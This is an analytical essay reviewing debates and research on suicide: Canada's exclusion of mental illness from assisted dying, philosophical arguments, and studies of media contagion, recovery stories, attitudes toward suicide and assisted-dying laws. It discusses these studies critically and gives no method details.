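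The witnesses disagreed most about whether anyone can tell that a mental illness is irremediable. Sanjeev Sockalingam, of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, said psychiatrists have no agreed criteria for deciding this. Others said clinicians can judge it from a long record of failed treatment. Claire Elyse Brosseau, who has had 35 years of treatment, objected in a statement to the committee that the exclusion rests on speculation about people like her.

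Both sides cited the Netherlands, where psychiatric cases rose from 2 in 2011 to 219 in 2024 but remain around 2% of all assisted deaths. Jim van Os, a Dutch witness, warned that Canada's numbers would go higher. Dutch doctors must agree that no reasonable alternative remains. Canadian patients, however, can decline treatments they find unacceptable, though Gupta stressed that refusing treatment does not automatically make them eligible.

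Senators Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026) rejected the recommendation in *Dissenting Report*. They wrote that more than two-thirds of the witnesses had already publicly opposed the change, and asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court. Their complaint that clinicians with experience assessing requests were absent is overstated, since two MAID providers testified. Legal scholars disagree about whether the exclusion is discriminatory. A Justice Department official told the committee that the constitution permits either policy, but no court has ruled on the exclusion under the current law.

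The government has followed the committee. *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID* (Van Dyk, 2026) reported the justice minister's announcement on 7 October, and the government introduced Bill C-41 on 27 October. The exclusion will end in March 2027 unless Parliament changes the law. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), the bill would remove that expiry date. It would also prevent a person with both a physical and a mental illness from using the mental illness to meet any part of the test for a "grievous and irremediable medical condition".

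The same bill would allow some advance requests. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) gives the example of an adult with Alzheimer's who specifies when they would want MAID. The person would still have to be suffering intolerably when they received it. This is close to the case that is difficult for Kant's argument, but here the patient may also no longer remember or share the wish by the time they receive MAID.

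### What a seminar answer needs

A student who asks an assistant whether suicide is ever justified first needs to know that this is several separate questions: whether the act is permissible, whether it is rational, whether other people should try to prevent it, and what the state should do. Someone can hold, for example, both that suicide is sometimes permissible and that friends should nearly always intervene.

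The strongest case that suicide can be permissible concerns a competent person who is near death, is suffering in ways medicine cannot relieve, and has long wished to die. Hume answers the objection that shortening life is unnatural, and Battin explains how such a choice can express dignity. The strongest case against draws on Velleman's argument that a person's worth does not depend on their welfare and Hecht's that people in despair are poor judges of their future. An answer that only contrasts Hume with Aquinas leaves out the best arguments on both sides.

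The answer should also include the limits these writers set on their arguments. Kant called suicide a violation of duty but left some hard cases open, including that of a man who expects an incurable disease to drive him mad and make him a danger to others. Hecht argues against suicide in despair and explicitly leaves aside decisions by people who are dying. Battin warned in 1980 that once a society accepts rational suicide, relatives and institutions could manipulate people into choosing it by making their circumstances worse or changing what they believe about their own worth.

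## What studies show about news reports, fiction and stories of recovery

Jennifer Michael Hecht's case for staying alive relies partly on the factual claim that one suicide can lead to others. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, accepted in 1897 that some people are suggestible, but did not believe imitation happens often enough to change a society's suicide rate. He therefore thought it useless to ban newspaper stories about suicide. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) dates the first evidence against him to 1974, when the American sociologist David Phillips showed that suicides rose after the *New York Times* published stories about them. Researchers have since published more than 150 studies of media reports and suicide.

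### How researchers measure contagion

Most of these studies count the suicides in a country or region before and after a report, then divide the later rate by the earlier one to get a rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means the rate did not change. If 100 people died by suicide in the month before a report and 110 in the month after, the ratio is 1.10, a rise of 10%.

Comparing two months can mislead, because suicides follow the seasons and long-term trends. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* charts monthly counts for the United States from 2010 through 2015. Counts were lowest in February, climbed over the summer, and tended to be higher each year than the year before. A comparison of February with June would show a rise regardless of news coverage. Better studies therefore use an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a model to several years of earlier data,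 project how many people would have died by suicide without the report, and compare the projection with the actual number. Williams, an American actor, died by suicide in August 2014, and US counts from then until December were markedly higher than in earlier years.

### Celebrity deaths and general reporting

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled the results of the better studies in a meta-analysis, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020). They included studies that compared deaths by suicide before and after non-fiction reports, covered the whole population instead of one group, and followed events for no more than two months. They excluded repeat analyses of the same celebrity in the same place, and studies with critical flaws. Of the 143 studies they read in full, 31 qualified. They judged 20 of these to be at moderate risk of bias and 11 at serious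 risk, and used only the 20 for their main estimates.

Across 14 studies, total suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) over a median of 28 days after news of a celebrity's suicide. In 11 studies of cases where the media reported the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues could not convert these percentages into deaths, because most of the studies did not report how many people would ordinarily have died. In the United States, about 3,800 people have died by suicide in an ordinary four weeks in recent years. A 13% rise from 3,800 would mean 494 more deaths, with a confidence interval of 304 to 684. In a population of about 340 million, that is roughly 1.5 more deaths per million people. So the effect could be very serious for a country and still leave the risk to most individual readers almost unchanged.

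An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies estimated the increase at 2.6 suicides per million people in the month after the reports. Domaradzki misquotes this as 2.6 per 100,000, which is ten times too high. An assistant that summarizes the literature could easily repeat the error.

The rises in total deaths and in deaths by one method suggest more than one mechanism. If reports only drew attention to a method, some people who would have died anyway might switch to it, and the total would stay the same. Since the total also rose, some readers may have identified with the person who died, or come to see suicide as a normal response to trouble. Admiration also seems to matter, since Domaradzki notes that suicides rise after the deaths of entertainers and political figures, but not after those of famous villains.

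The meta-analysis also covered general reporting, meaning any news item about suicide, whether or not it concerns a celebrity. Five studies gave a rate ratio of 1.002 for each additional article, with an interval from 0.997 to 1.008. This result counts against the idea that any mention of suicide is dangerous, but it does not prove that ordinary coverage is harmless. The ratio is for one article, and if the effects multiply, ten more articles could be associated with anything from a 3% fall in suicides to an 8% rise. The median follow-up was a single day, and the studies mixed stories that might do harm with stories that might help. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say that they cannot exclude an association for certain types of reporting.

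### Doubts about the news studies

All of this research compares whole populations, so nobody knows whether the people who died had seen the reports. Something else in the same weeks, such as bad economic news, could have raised the number of deaths. But deaths by the reported method rose more than deaths by other methods, which makes coincidence a less convincing explanation, since an economic shock would not normally have that effect. Some studies of individuals have also found that stories about suicide worsen mood and suicidal thoughts, especially in people who have considered suicide before.

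A more awkward problem is how researchers choose their cases. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, on South Korea, points out that earlier studies often examined a single celebrity or a group the researchers had picked themselves, without saying how they chose. Researchers are more likely to study a death that seemed to have an impact, and journals may be more likely to publish the study if it finds one. The meta-analysis contains signs of this. Small studies that found little effect appeared to be missing, and studies of one celebrity found a 17% rise, while studies of several found 8%. Three of the 14 studies concerned Robin Williams, and the estimate fell from 13% to 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only one of them.

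They also say that 13% may be too low for the most famous people, because some studies included regional politicians whom most of the public had never heard of. For a typical public figure, 8% is probably a better guess than 13%, but the effect of a much-loved entertainer's death may be larger than 13%.

The estimates vary far more than chance would explain. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found that suicides rose 16.4% within one day of reports in South Korea, while a study of 109 celebrity suicides in Japan found an immediate rise of 4.7%. The 13% is therefore an average over very different countries, people and styles of coverage, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a particular story.

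Reviews that count studies give a more mixed picture. The sociologist Steven Stack combined findings from 55 studies and found an apparent Werther effect in only 36% of them. Domaradzki reviewed 98 research articles, of which 69 reported harm, 16 no effect, 9 mixed results and 4 a protective effect. The four protective results involved newspaper strikes or new reporting guidelines, not stories of recovery. Counting is a poor method, though, because it gives a small, careless study the same weight as a large, careful one, and treats a small rise that missed statistical significance as evidence of no effect. For the same reason, the 69 studies don't justify Domaradzki's statement that most research shows the relationship to be "causal and real".

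Studies lasting a few weeks cannot show how many of the people who died after a report would have died by suicide later anyway. Some might have, but suicidal crises are often short, so many might have lived.

Despite these doubts, the evidence that suicides rise after heavy coverage of an admired celebrity's suicide is fairly strong. It comes from several continents, and the estimated rise remained at 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added the weaker studies, though its exact size is uncertain. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (2026) found only three studies on the separate question of whether guidelines for journalists reduce deaths.

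Suicidality can also spread between close friends and peers, particularly among adolescents, according to a 2026 meta-analysis by Gavan and colleagues, summarized in National Elf Service's *Can You ‘Catch’ Suicide?* But friends tend to resemble each other and share the same troubles, which makes it hard to tell how much they influence each other.

### Fiction and *13 Reasons Why*

There is much less good evidence on fiction than on news. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only twelve usable studies of television and film, six that counted suicides and six that counted attempts. Nine date from the last century. Most had serious faults, such as ignoring long-term trends, and only two of each kind were good enough for the main analysis.

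The two better studies of suicides concern the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about a 17-year-old character who dies by suicide. Mental health organizations had criticized the series for depicting the death explicitly, making it seem futile to ask for help, and suggesting that a suicide might have good effects on other people. One study used data from the United States and the other from Ontario, Canada. Their combined estimate was an 18% rise in suicides among young people, with an interval of 9% to 27%. For suicide attempts, the combined estimate from the two better studies was a 33% rise, but the interval ran from a 16% fall to a 109% rise, which is too wide to show whether attempts rose or fell.

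The 18% figure applies to one series, not to fiction in general. Two of the reviewers also led the two studies that figure is based on, and the review found likely publication bias among the studies of suicide.

Other researchers disputed whether the series had any such effect. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues had separately reported an increase in suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17, with a strong and lasting effect among boys. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, objected that contagion should have been stronger among girls, because the main character is a girl, and that suicides among boys had already been rising steeply from 2016 to 2017. Romer analyzed the same data with a model that removed the national trend and the tendency of each month to resemble the previous one. The increase among boys in April, after the release, was no greater than the increase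 in March, before most viewers could have seen the series, and there was no effect in later months. Suicides among girls rose slightly in April alone, but the rise was not statistically significant.

In *Formal Comment*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied that boys might well identify with the character's distress, and that boys account for most suicides in this age group. They also suggested that advance promotion of the series could explain the rise in March. In *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, Romer (2020) answered that an effect should follow its cause, and that no contagion researcher would expect promotion alone to have as much effect as the series.

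Bridge and colleagues have the better argument about boys and girls, because a viewer can identify with someone of the other sex, and a change is easier to detect in a group with more deaths. Romer is more convincing about the timing. A rise that begins before its supposed cause usually has another cause, and there is no independent evidence that trailers have such an effect.

The 18% estimate does not include the study by Bridge and colleagues, although the American study it draws on covers the same country and months. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reanalyzed both studies in the meta-analysis with a separate term for March, the month before release, so that it counted as neither before nor after. This keeps the rise in suicides that March from distorting the comparison, but it does not explain the rise.

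A 2019 meta-analysis by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found no evidence of imitation after fictional suicides. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that it combined experiments with population studies, mixed suicides with outcomes such as symptoms of depression, and left out several important studies. These are good reasons to doubt Ferguson's conclusion that fiction has no effect, but they don't show that it has one, because the stricter review has so few good studies left.

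The series may have helped some viewers. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023) reviewed 27 articles about it. Some articles reported less stigma and more willingness to discuss mental health and seek help, while others reported more suicidal ideation and self-harm among vulnerable viewers. Both findings could be true of different people, and an average over all viewers would not show the difference.

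A few researchers have asked patients directly, which avoids the problem of not knowing who watched. In the week after a 1996 episode of the British hospital drama *Casualty*, hospitals saw 17% more cases of the kind of self-harm it had shown. According to Domaradzki, 20% of patients said the episode had influenced their decision. Patients may be wrong about what influenced them, but their answers are closer to evidence about individuals than a national count is.

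### The study that named the Papageno effect

If some stories increase suicides, others might reduce them. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) tested this idea with Austrian newspapers in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*. They collected articles that mentioned suicide in the country's eleven largest papers during the first half of 2005. They kept 497 after discarding those that used suicide as a metaphor, reported on suicide bombings or were otherwise irrelevant. For each article, they compared the suicide rate where the newspaper circulated in the week from publication with the rate there in the week that began 14 days earlier. They skipped the week in between in case television had already covered the story.

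Only 26 of the articles focused on someone who had thought about suicide but had not attempted it. Suicide rates tended to fall after these articles, with a correlation of −0.15. The researchers then used a statistical method to group articles with similar features. Suicide rates also tended to fall after articles in the "mastery of crisis" group, which were about people who had found other ways to cope. The correlation was −0.11, so group membership accounted for just over 1% of the variation in suicide rates. The researchers named this protective effect after Papageno.

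Two other groups of articles had correlations of about the same size in the opposite direction. Suicide rates tended to rise after articles that reported statistics and research, and after articles that quoted experts. The articles that quoted experts had more of the features that guidelines recommend than any other group did, and many gave contact details for a support service. One explanation is that newspapers mixed this useful information with alarming claims about worsening social problems. Another is that journalists call experts and print helpline numbers when suicides are already rising.

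The study suggests a promising hypothesis, that stories of recovery prevent suicides, but its correlations can't show that they do, just as they can't show that helpline numbers cause suicides. The result for articles on suicidal ideation remained significant after adjustment for other features, while the result for contact details narrowly did not. The researchers tested more than 40 features, so chance alone would probably produce a couple of significant results. Articles that appeared at the same time in the same area also shared the same change in suicide rates, so the 497 articles are weaker evidence than 497 independent observations would be.

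### Trials of recovery stories

Trials can test the hypothesis properly because researchers randomly assign who sees the story. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained the original data from eight randomized trials in Austria and Australia, with 2,350 participants. The stories ranged from newspaper articles of about 500 words to a three-hour television documentary. None described a suicide or a near-fatal attempt. The control groups saw something similar in form but unrelated to suicide, such as an article about vaccination or a website about the Boy Scouts.

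The main analysis used the six trials in which people told their own stories, and only those participants who were already somewhat vulnerable, most often because they scored above the middle of their trial's group on a questionnaire about suicidal ideation. Of these 633 people, 569 completed the follow-up. Those who had seen a recovery story scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on suicidal ideation than the control group (interval 0.04 to 0.39). This is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the story group would score lower than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the stories had no effect.

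Across all participants in the same trials, the difference was 0.06 and could easily be due to chance. Adding stories told by professionals or peers reduced the effect among vulnerable people to 0.13, which was no longer statistically significant. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

It makes sense that people with few suicidal thoughts would not benefit, since their scores have little room to fall. But the researchers had registered a plan to report results by level of vulnerability, and only later decided to make vulnerable participants the main analysis. They disclosed the change and explained, sensibly, that these are the people prevention has to reach. Still, the positive result would be more convincing if they had chosen this analysis in advance.

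Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe the effect as lasting up to four weeks, which somewhat overstates the evidence. Three of the six trials in the main analysis measured suicidal ideation immediately after the story, two measured it a week later, and only the trial of the documentary *Man Up* measured it after four weeks. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* (2026) lists that trial among five that found no significant effect on suicidal ideation. So there is reasonable evidence for an immediate effect, some for an effect after a week, and hardly any for an effect after a month.

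Only one of the six trials, *Man Up*, measured suicidal ideation with a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Four measured people's reasons for living, mainly their belief that they could survive and cope, and one used a test of automatic associations. Stronger reasons for living are good, but they are not the same as fewer suicidal thoughts.

Among the people studied, those at greatest risk may benefit most from stories of recovery. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026) describes one of the pooled trials, with 266 adults who had recently had suicidal ideation or attempted suicide. An article by a person with lived experience reduced their measured suicide risk immediately and a week later. The effect was small, but stronger in people with a recent attempt, and the researchers found no sign that the article increased risk in the short term. This may reassure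 people who fear that talking about recovery is dangerous. Separate research examines whether it is safe to ask someone directly about suicide.

Newer studies have tried other formats. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports experimental evidence that influencers' posts about hope and recovery can have a preventive effect. For *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* (2025), Harness, Gardner and colleagues filmed interviews with young people who had come through a suicidal crisis and showed the films to young adults who had experienced suicidal ideation in the past month. They tested whether viewers found the films acceptable and appropriate. The pilot had no control group, so it could not show whether the films reduced ideation.

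Follow-up is short even in trials with new groups of participants. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) followed 172 patients, nearly all of them in hospital, for one week. *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) followed 299 adolescents for four weeks.

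### Counting deaths and asking volunteers

The 13% rise after celebrity deaths and the 0.22 fall after recovery stories can't be weighed against each other. The 13% is a change in the number of deaths across whole populations, while the 0.22 is a change in how volunteers answered a questionnaire, usually within a week. The news studies measure deaths, the outcome that matters most, but cannot prove what caused the rise. The trials can show that the story caused the change in answers, but nobody knows how many deaths, if any, such a change prevents.

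The difference exists partly because researchers cannot ethically expose people deliberately to reports that might lead to suicides. Such a trial would also be too large to run. At the American rate used above, it would need well over 100 million participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13% change in suicides over four weeks.

Suicidal ideation is a poor substitute measure for suicide deaths because it is so much more common. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey estimate that 9.4 million American adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, about 200 times the number who die by suicide. A story could comfort many of these people without reaching the few who would otherwise have died, or prevent some deaths while hardly changing the average ideation score.

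A few studies have looked for a protective effect on deaths. When the 2022 meta-analysis appeared, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues knew of four that had compared stories about suicidal ideation with later suicides in the population. Three suggested fewer suicides and one found no association. *Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2023) linked some narratives in Toronto media reports to fewer suicides. Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, describes a study of a hip-hop song about surviving a suicidal crisis. While the song received wide attention, calls to a crisis line increased sharply and suicides in the United States were 5.5% lower than expected, or about 245 fewer deaths. These studies have the same weaknesses as the research on harm, including coincident events and the choice of memorable cases, so anyone who doubts the Werther effect on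 those grounds has the same reasons to doubt the song's effect.

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for protection, mainly because more researchers have studied harm, in more countries, with deaths as the outcome. Much of the work on both sides comes from one network of researchers around Thomas Niederkrotenthaler in Vienna. Members of the team that pooled the eight trials had also run all of them, although two outside researchers assessed the trials' quality. We would learn more from independent trials in other countries than from another pooled analysis of the same data.

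Research on books that argue for suicide is a separate and smaller field. The BMJ's *Responsible communication on suicide in the media is essential* (2020), a comment on the news meta-analysis, called for research into how the findings apply to other media and audiences. For instance, one of Seneca's letters admires the death of Marcellinus, and the next describes Seneca's own recovery. The trials compared a recovery story with material unrelated to suicide, so they give no direct evidence that reading the second letter would make someone who has just read the first any safer.

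## What is known about books and arguments that defend suicide

A text could raise a reader's risk of suicide by giving practical information, presenting someone the reader identifies with, or changing what the reader believes is permissible. A single book can do all three, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

Philosophy mostly affects what readers believe. A student convinced by Hume's essay will think that suicide is permissible in more cases than they had supposed. Some philosophical works also describe people readers may identify with. Domaradzki distinguishes identifying with people who share one's age, sex or troubles from identifying with people one admires, and Seneca's letters allow both, since they describe an ill friend as well as famous statesmen. No argument about whether suicide is permissible depends on practical information, so a teacher or an AI assistant can leave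 out an ancient author's description of how someone died.

The meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues measured the effects of news reports, so it can't establish the effects of arguments that defend suicide. The evidence on books is older and more limited.

### Goethe's *Werther*

The sympathetic hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) defends suicide, arguing at length with Albert, the fiancé of the woman he loves, that people who end their lives are not simply weak. Theologians in Leipzig complained that the book recommended suicide. If any readers died by suicide because of the book, nobody can now tell whether the argument or the hero influenced them.

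Many writers, including Domaradzki, say that numerous suicides across Europe followed the publication of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. Mellmann (2013), in *Was man wissen kann* ("What one can know"), lists all fifteen cases that literary historians had traced, thirteen of them by 1790 and two in the 1830s. Nearly all are known only from other people's comments. The evidence for one is a letter whose writer asks whether a rumor is true. The main exception is a case with a published collection of letters by the person who died, though the letters may not be authentic.

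Achim Hölter, who checked the sources, concluded that there were a few suicides with no proven connection to one another, more that people linked to the novel on doubtful grounds, and almost certainly no epidemic. Martin Andree, who compiled most of the list, suspects that many cases went unrecorded. Mellmann answers that the novel's critics badly wanted proof that it was dangerous and would have documented any clear case in detail. This is a convincing argument against a large wave of deaths, but less so against scattered ones, which families had strong reasons to hide. No reliable suicide statistics survive from the period to check either view.

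The psychologist David Lester has proposed Otto Weininger's theoretical work *Sex and Character* (1903) as a better historical example. Lester's paper, *A Possible Suicide Epidemic After Weininger's "Sex and Character"*, says the book may have led to an epidemic of suicide among young, educated Jewish women. This would be the closest known case to a philosophy book causing deaths. But Lester wrote the paper to alert other researchers to the possibility, and Weininger himself died by suicide the year the book appeared, so any later deaths could have been a response to news of his death rather than to his theory.

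*The werther effect revisited* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) used Google's collection of scanned books to measure how much American books discussed suicide each year from 1950 to 2000, and tested whether this helped to predict the national suicide rate after allowing for coverage in the *New York Times* and in films. Only nonfiction did, which is the reverse of what the legend about Goethe's novel would suggest. The result is hard to interpret because nobody knows who read the books, and nonfiction about suicide includes psychiatry textbooks, memoirs and prevention manuals. Authors may also write more about suicide when they notice that the problem is growing.

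### *Final Exit*

In March 1991 the Hemlock Society, an American organization that advocated voluntary euthanasia, published Derek Humphry's *Final Exit*, which became a best-seller. The book, written for people with terminal illnesses, argued for a right to die and recommended particular methods of suicide.

Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993, *New England Journal of Medicine*) examined suicides in New York City in the year after publication. Deaths by one of the recommended methods rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. Marzuk and colleagues (1994, *American Journal of Psychiatry*) then compared suicides across the United States in 1990 and 1991. Deaths by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437, or 30.8%, and deaths by the other rose from 3,143 to 3,314, or 5.4%. They found no change in deaths by any other method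 or in the total.

The larger rise is much bigger than chance would normally produce, and the smaller one is near the limit of what chance could explain. Together they come to 274 deaths. About 31,000 Americans died by suicide each year at that time, so 274 additional deaths would have raised the total by less than 1%, which is about how much it varies from year to year. The researchers would therefore probably have seen an unchanged total whether all 274 people would otherwise have died by other means or would otherwise have lived. It is unknown whether the number of deaths changed, although their distribution did.

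These studies are reasonable evidence that practical information matters. If the book had acted mainly by making suicide seem more acceptable, deaths by other methods should have risen too, though a small rise would have been undetectable for the same reason as before. Marzuk and colleagues also mention that Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who publicly helped patients to die, was getting a lot of publicity at the time, which could have influenced some of the same people. The national study counted the first weeks of 1991, before the book was on sale, so it may slightly understate the change.

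### Believing that suicide is acceptable

The most important way philosophy might affect suicide is by changing what people believe. Survey researchers have studied this by asking people whether suicide is acceptable and later finding out whether they died by suicide.

Many American adults believe that people sometimes have a moral right to end their own lives. In Pew Research Center's *Views on End-of-Life Medical Treatments* (2013), 62% thought so of a person in great pain with no hope of improvement, and 56% of someone with an incurable disease. Fewer agreed when living had become a burden to the person (38%) or when the person was an extremely heavy burden on their family (32%). *Charting almost 50 years of public attitudes toward suicide* (Sides, 2026) explains that the General Social Survey, an American study, has asked similar questions since 1977. They cover people who have an incurable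 disease, have gone bankrupt, have dishonored their family, or are tired of living.

*Beliefs About Suicide Acceptability in the United States* (Phillips, Luth and Suitor, 2020) matched 31,838 people who took a survey between 1978 and 2010 to death records through 2014. People who had called suicide acceptable were more likely to die by suicide later, in some cases about twice as likely. The link appeared among people over 55 but not among those aged 33 to 54. It was strongest for people who accepted suicide after bankruptcy or family dishonor, which few philosophers would defend. Accepting suicide for a person with an incurable illness, the usual case in philosophy, was a weaker predictor.

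Even a doubled risk is small for any one person. Sides gives the American suicide rate in 2023 as 14.1 deaths per 100,000 people. At twice that rate, more than 99.9% of people who hold the belief would not die by suicide in a given year, so the belief is of little use for identifying who is in danger.

These findings are also based on few deaths. *Exploring Prospective Predictors of Completed Suicides* (Feigelman, Rosen and Gorman, 2014) used the same survey up to 2002 to compare 141 people who later died by suicide with 9,115 who died of other causes. Those who died by suicide had been more accepting of it. If one respondent in ten accepted suicide after bankruptcy, about 14 of the 141 would have held that view if it had no link to suicide, and about 26 if people who held it had twice the risk. The finding would then depend on a dozen people. Both teams used the same survey, so the second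 result does not independently confirm the first.

*Differences in suicide acceptability by farming-related occupation, demographic, and religiosity factors* cites a study of adolescents and young adults in which those who found suicide highly acceptable had 13 times the odds of planning it. But people who are already planning suicide have usually come to find it acceptable, so even an association this strong is only weak evidence of which came first.

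### From distress to belief

The link may well exist because distress leads to the belief. A person who has been depressed for years may come to think that suicide is a reasonable response to trouble because it has begun to look like one in their own life. If so, their survey answer is a sign of the distress that raises their risk, and changing their opinion would not affect that risk.

Several studies fit this account. *Social Support and Suicide Risk Among Chinese University Students* reports that students with more support found suicide less acceptable, partly because they were less anxious and depressed. In *The Relationship between Attitudes toward Suicide and Family History of Suicide*, a Japanese survey with 5,117 complete questionnaires, people who had lost a relative to suicide had 1.57 times the odds of believing that nobody can prevent a suicide. In *Attitudes to suicide following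 the suicide of a friend or relative*, Pitman, Nesse and colleagues (2017) studied 429 bereaved young adults in Britain because they suspected that losing someone to suicide changes people's attitudes to it. All three studies questioned people only once, so they can't show the order of events either.

A long gap between the interview and the death, as in the American data, makes a passing crisis a less likely explanation. It doesn't rule out recurrent depression, or something else that affects both the belief and the risk, such as isolation. Feigelman and colleagues found that those who died by suicide had also been less religious and more likely to own a gun. Agnew (1998), in *The approval of suicide*, proposed that people approve of suicide more when they have had serious problems they could not solve, when others have taught them beliefs favorable to suicide, and when they have weak ties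 to other people. Only the second of these factors would implicate a philosophy course, and all three could be true at once.

*Attitudes of acceptability and lack of condemnation toward suicide may be predictive* (Galynker, Yaseen and colleagues, 2015) came closer to separating belief from distress, because all 91 participants were in hospital for suicidality. Accepting attitudes toward suicide seemed to help predict who would attempt it within two months of discharge. But the researchers reached only 40 people for the follow-up, so the finding is preliminary.

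Comparisons between communities, however, count against the view that a more permissive culture must have more suicides. *Effect of community attitudes on suicide mortality in South Korea* (2024) found lower suicide mortality in areas with more permissive attitudes, and *The Acceptability of Suicide Among Rural Residents, Urban Residents, and College Students* found no clear relation between how accepting a group in China was and its suicide rate. Perhaps people who expect less condemnation are quicker to tell someone that they are struggling, but this is a guess.

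Accepting a right to suicide also doesn't make people indifferent to prevention. *The impact of suicide beliefs on support for suicide prevention and physician-assisted suicide* (2025) describes a survey that asked 1,087 people in Taiwan about two philosophical claims, that people have a right to suicide and that suicide can be rational. Between 85% and 95% of all respondents supported each prevention measure listed.

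### Suicide rates after assisted dying laws

When a legislature permits assisted dying, it publicly declares that some chosen deaths are acceptable, and some critics expect this to increase other suicides. In 1995 Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, predicted the opposite. He reasoned that a person with a degenerative illness may end their life early for fear of being unable to act later. Someone who knows that help will be available can wait, and may then discover that the diagnosis was wrong or that life with the illness is better than they expected.

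Girma and Paton (2022), in *Is assisted suicide a substitute for unassisted suicide?*, turned this reasoning into a simple economic model. If an assisted death is as hard to choose as an unassisted one, both unassisted suicides and total suicides, including assisted ones, should fall. If it is easier to choose, some people who would never have died by suicide will request it, and the total could rise or fall. Unassisted suicides should still fall, especially among older people, who are more likely to be terminally ill.

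So far there is little sign that unassisted suicide falls where euthanasia or assisted suicide is legal. Doherty, Axe and Jones (2022), in *Investigating the relationship between euthanasia and/or assisted suicide*, found six studies, from Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States. None showed an overall decrease in unassisted suicide. The studies that adjusted for social and economic conditions all estimated an increase, but most of these increases were not statistically significant.

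Girma and Paton's own analysis covers nine American states and the District of Columbia, with data from 1990 to 2019. They estimate that total suicides were about 18% higher than they would have been without assisted suicide laws. That figure counts assisted deaths as suicides, so it would rise after almost any such law unless unassisted suicides fell by as much. For unassisted suicides alone, their main model implies an increase of roughly 6%. This increase disappeared when they allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend.

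Much of the disagreement is about whether to include those state trends. If suicides in Oregon were already growing faster than elsewhere for unrelated reasons, a model without state trends will count the difference as an effect of the law. But if a law changes attitudes slowly, its effect will look like a trend, and a model with state trends will remove part of that effect. With or without state trends, the age pattern doesn't fit Posner's argument well. Unassisted suicides among people over 64 showed no significant change, and the clearest increase was among those aged 35 to 64, few of whom would qualify for an assisted death.

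Sutton and colleagues' *Associations Between the Legalization and Implementation of Medical Aid in Dying* (2024) used monthly American data on 927,929 suicides from 1995 to 2021 and a model that takes geography into account. It found no significant association between suicide rates and either the passage of a law or its coming into use. States with such laws had higher suicide rates, which the researchers attribute to differences that already existed. Nanner's *The impact of assisted dying on suicidality* reports no change in Belgium after its 2002 law. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the paper's estimates is a rise of 0.73 per 100,000, with an interval from a fall of 5.7 to a rise of 7.2. Belgium's rate is around 20 per 100,000, so the interval is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

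Some of the researchers are not disinterested. David Albert Jones helped write the six-study review and grade its studies, and also co-wrote, with David Paton, one of the studies graded as high quality. *Suicide Prevention* (2022) identifies Jones as director of the Anscombe Bioethics Centre in Oxford, a Catholic institute. Jocelyn Downie, who supports access to assisted dying, co-wrote a published critique of the Jones and Paton study, *Does Legalization of Medical Assistance in Dying Affect Rates of Non-Assisted Suicide?* (2017). None of this makes anyone's numbers wrong, but independent replication would help.

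Evidence about individual patients is mixed in the same way. Doherty and colleagues describe 100 people in Belgium who requested euthanasia for mental illness. Eight had their requests accepted but then withdrew them, because knowing they had the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. Posner would expect this. Six others died by unassisted suicide before the study ended.

Assisted dying laws probably do not reduce unassisted suicide much, and they may increase it slightly. Even a confirmed increase would be weak evidence about the effects of philosophical arguments, because these laws change news coverage and medical practice as well as beliefs.

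### The missing trial

No published study appears to have measured whether taking a philosophy or ethics course, or reading Seneca or Camus, changes suicidal ideation, so nobody can say with confidence whether these texts are safe or dangerous for a reader in distress. Generations of students have read them without any obvious rise in suicides, but an effect on a few vulnerable readers would be very hard to notice.

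A randomized trial could provide much of the missing evidence. Researchers could assign students in introductory courses to one of three sets of readings. One group would read Seneca's defense of suicide in Letter 70. Another would read the same letter with his account of his own recovery in Letter 78 and a modern objection such as Hecht's. The third would read about an equally grim but unrelated subject, such as the ethics of punishment. Editors would remove practical details from all the texts. Students would answer a standard questionnaire on suicidal ideation before the readings, immediately afterwards, one week later, and three months later. Each time, they would also say when they think suicide is permissible, so that researchers could see whether their beliefs changed and whether ideation changed as well.

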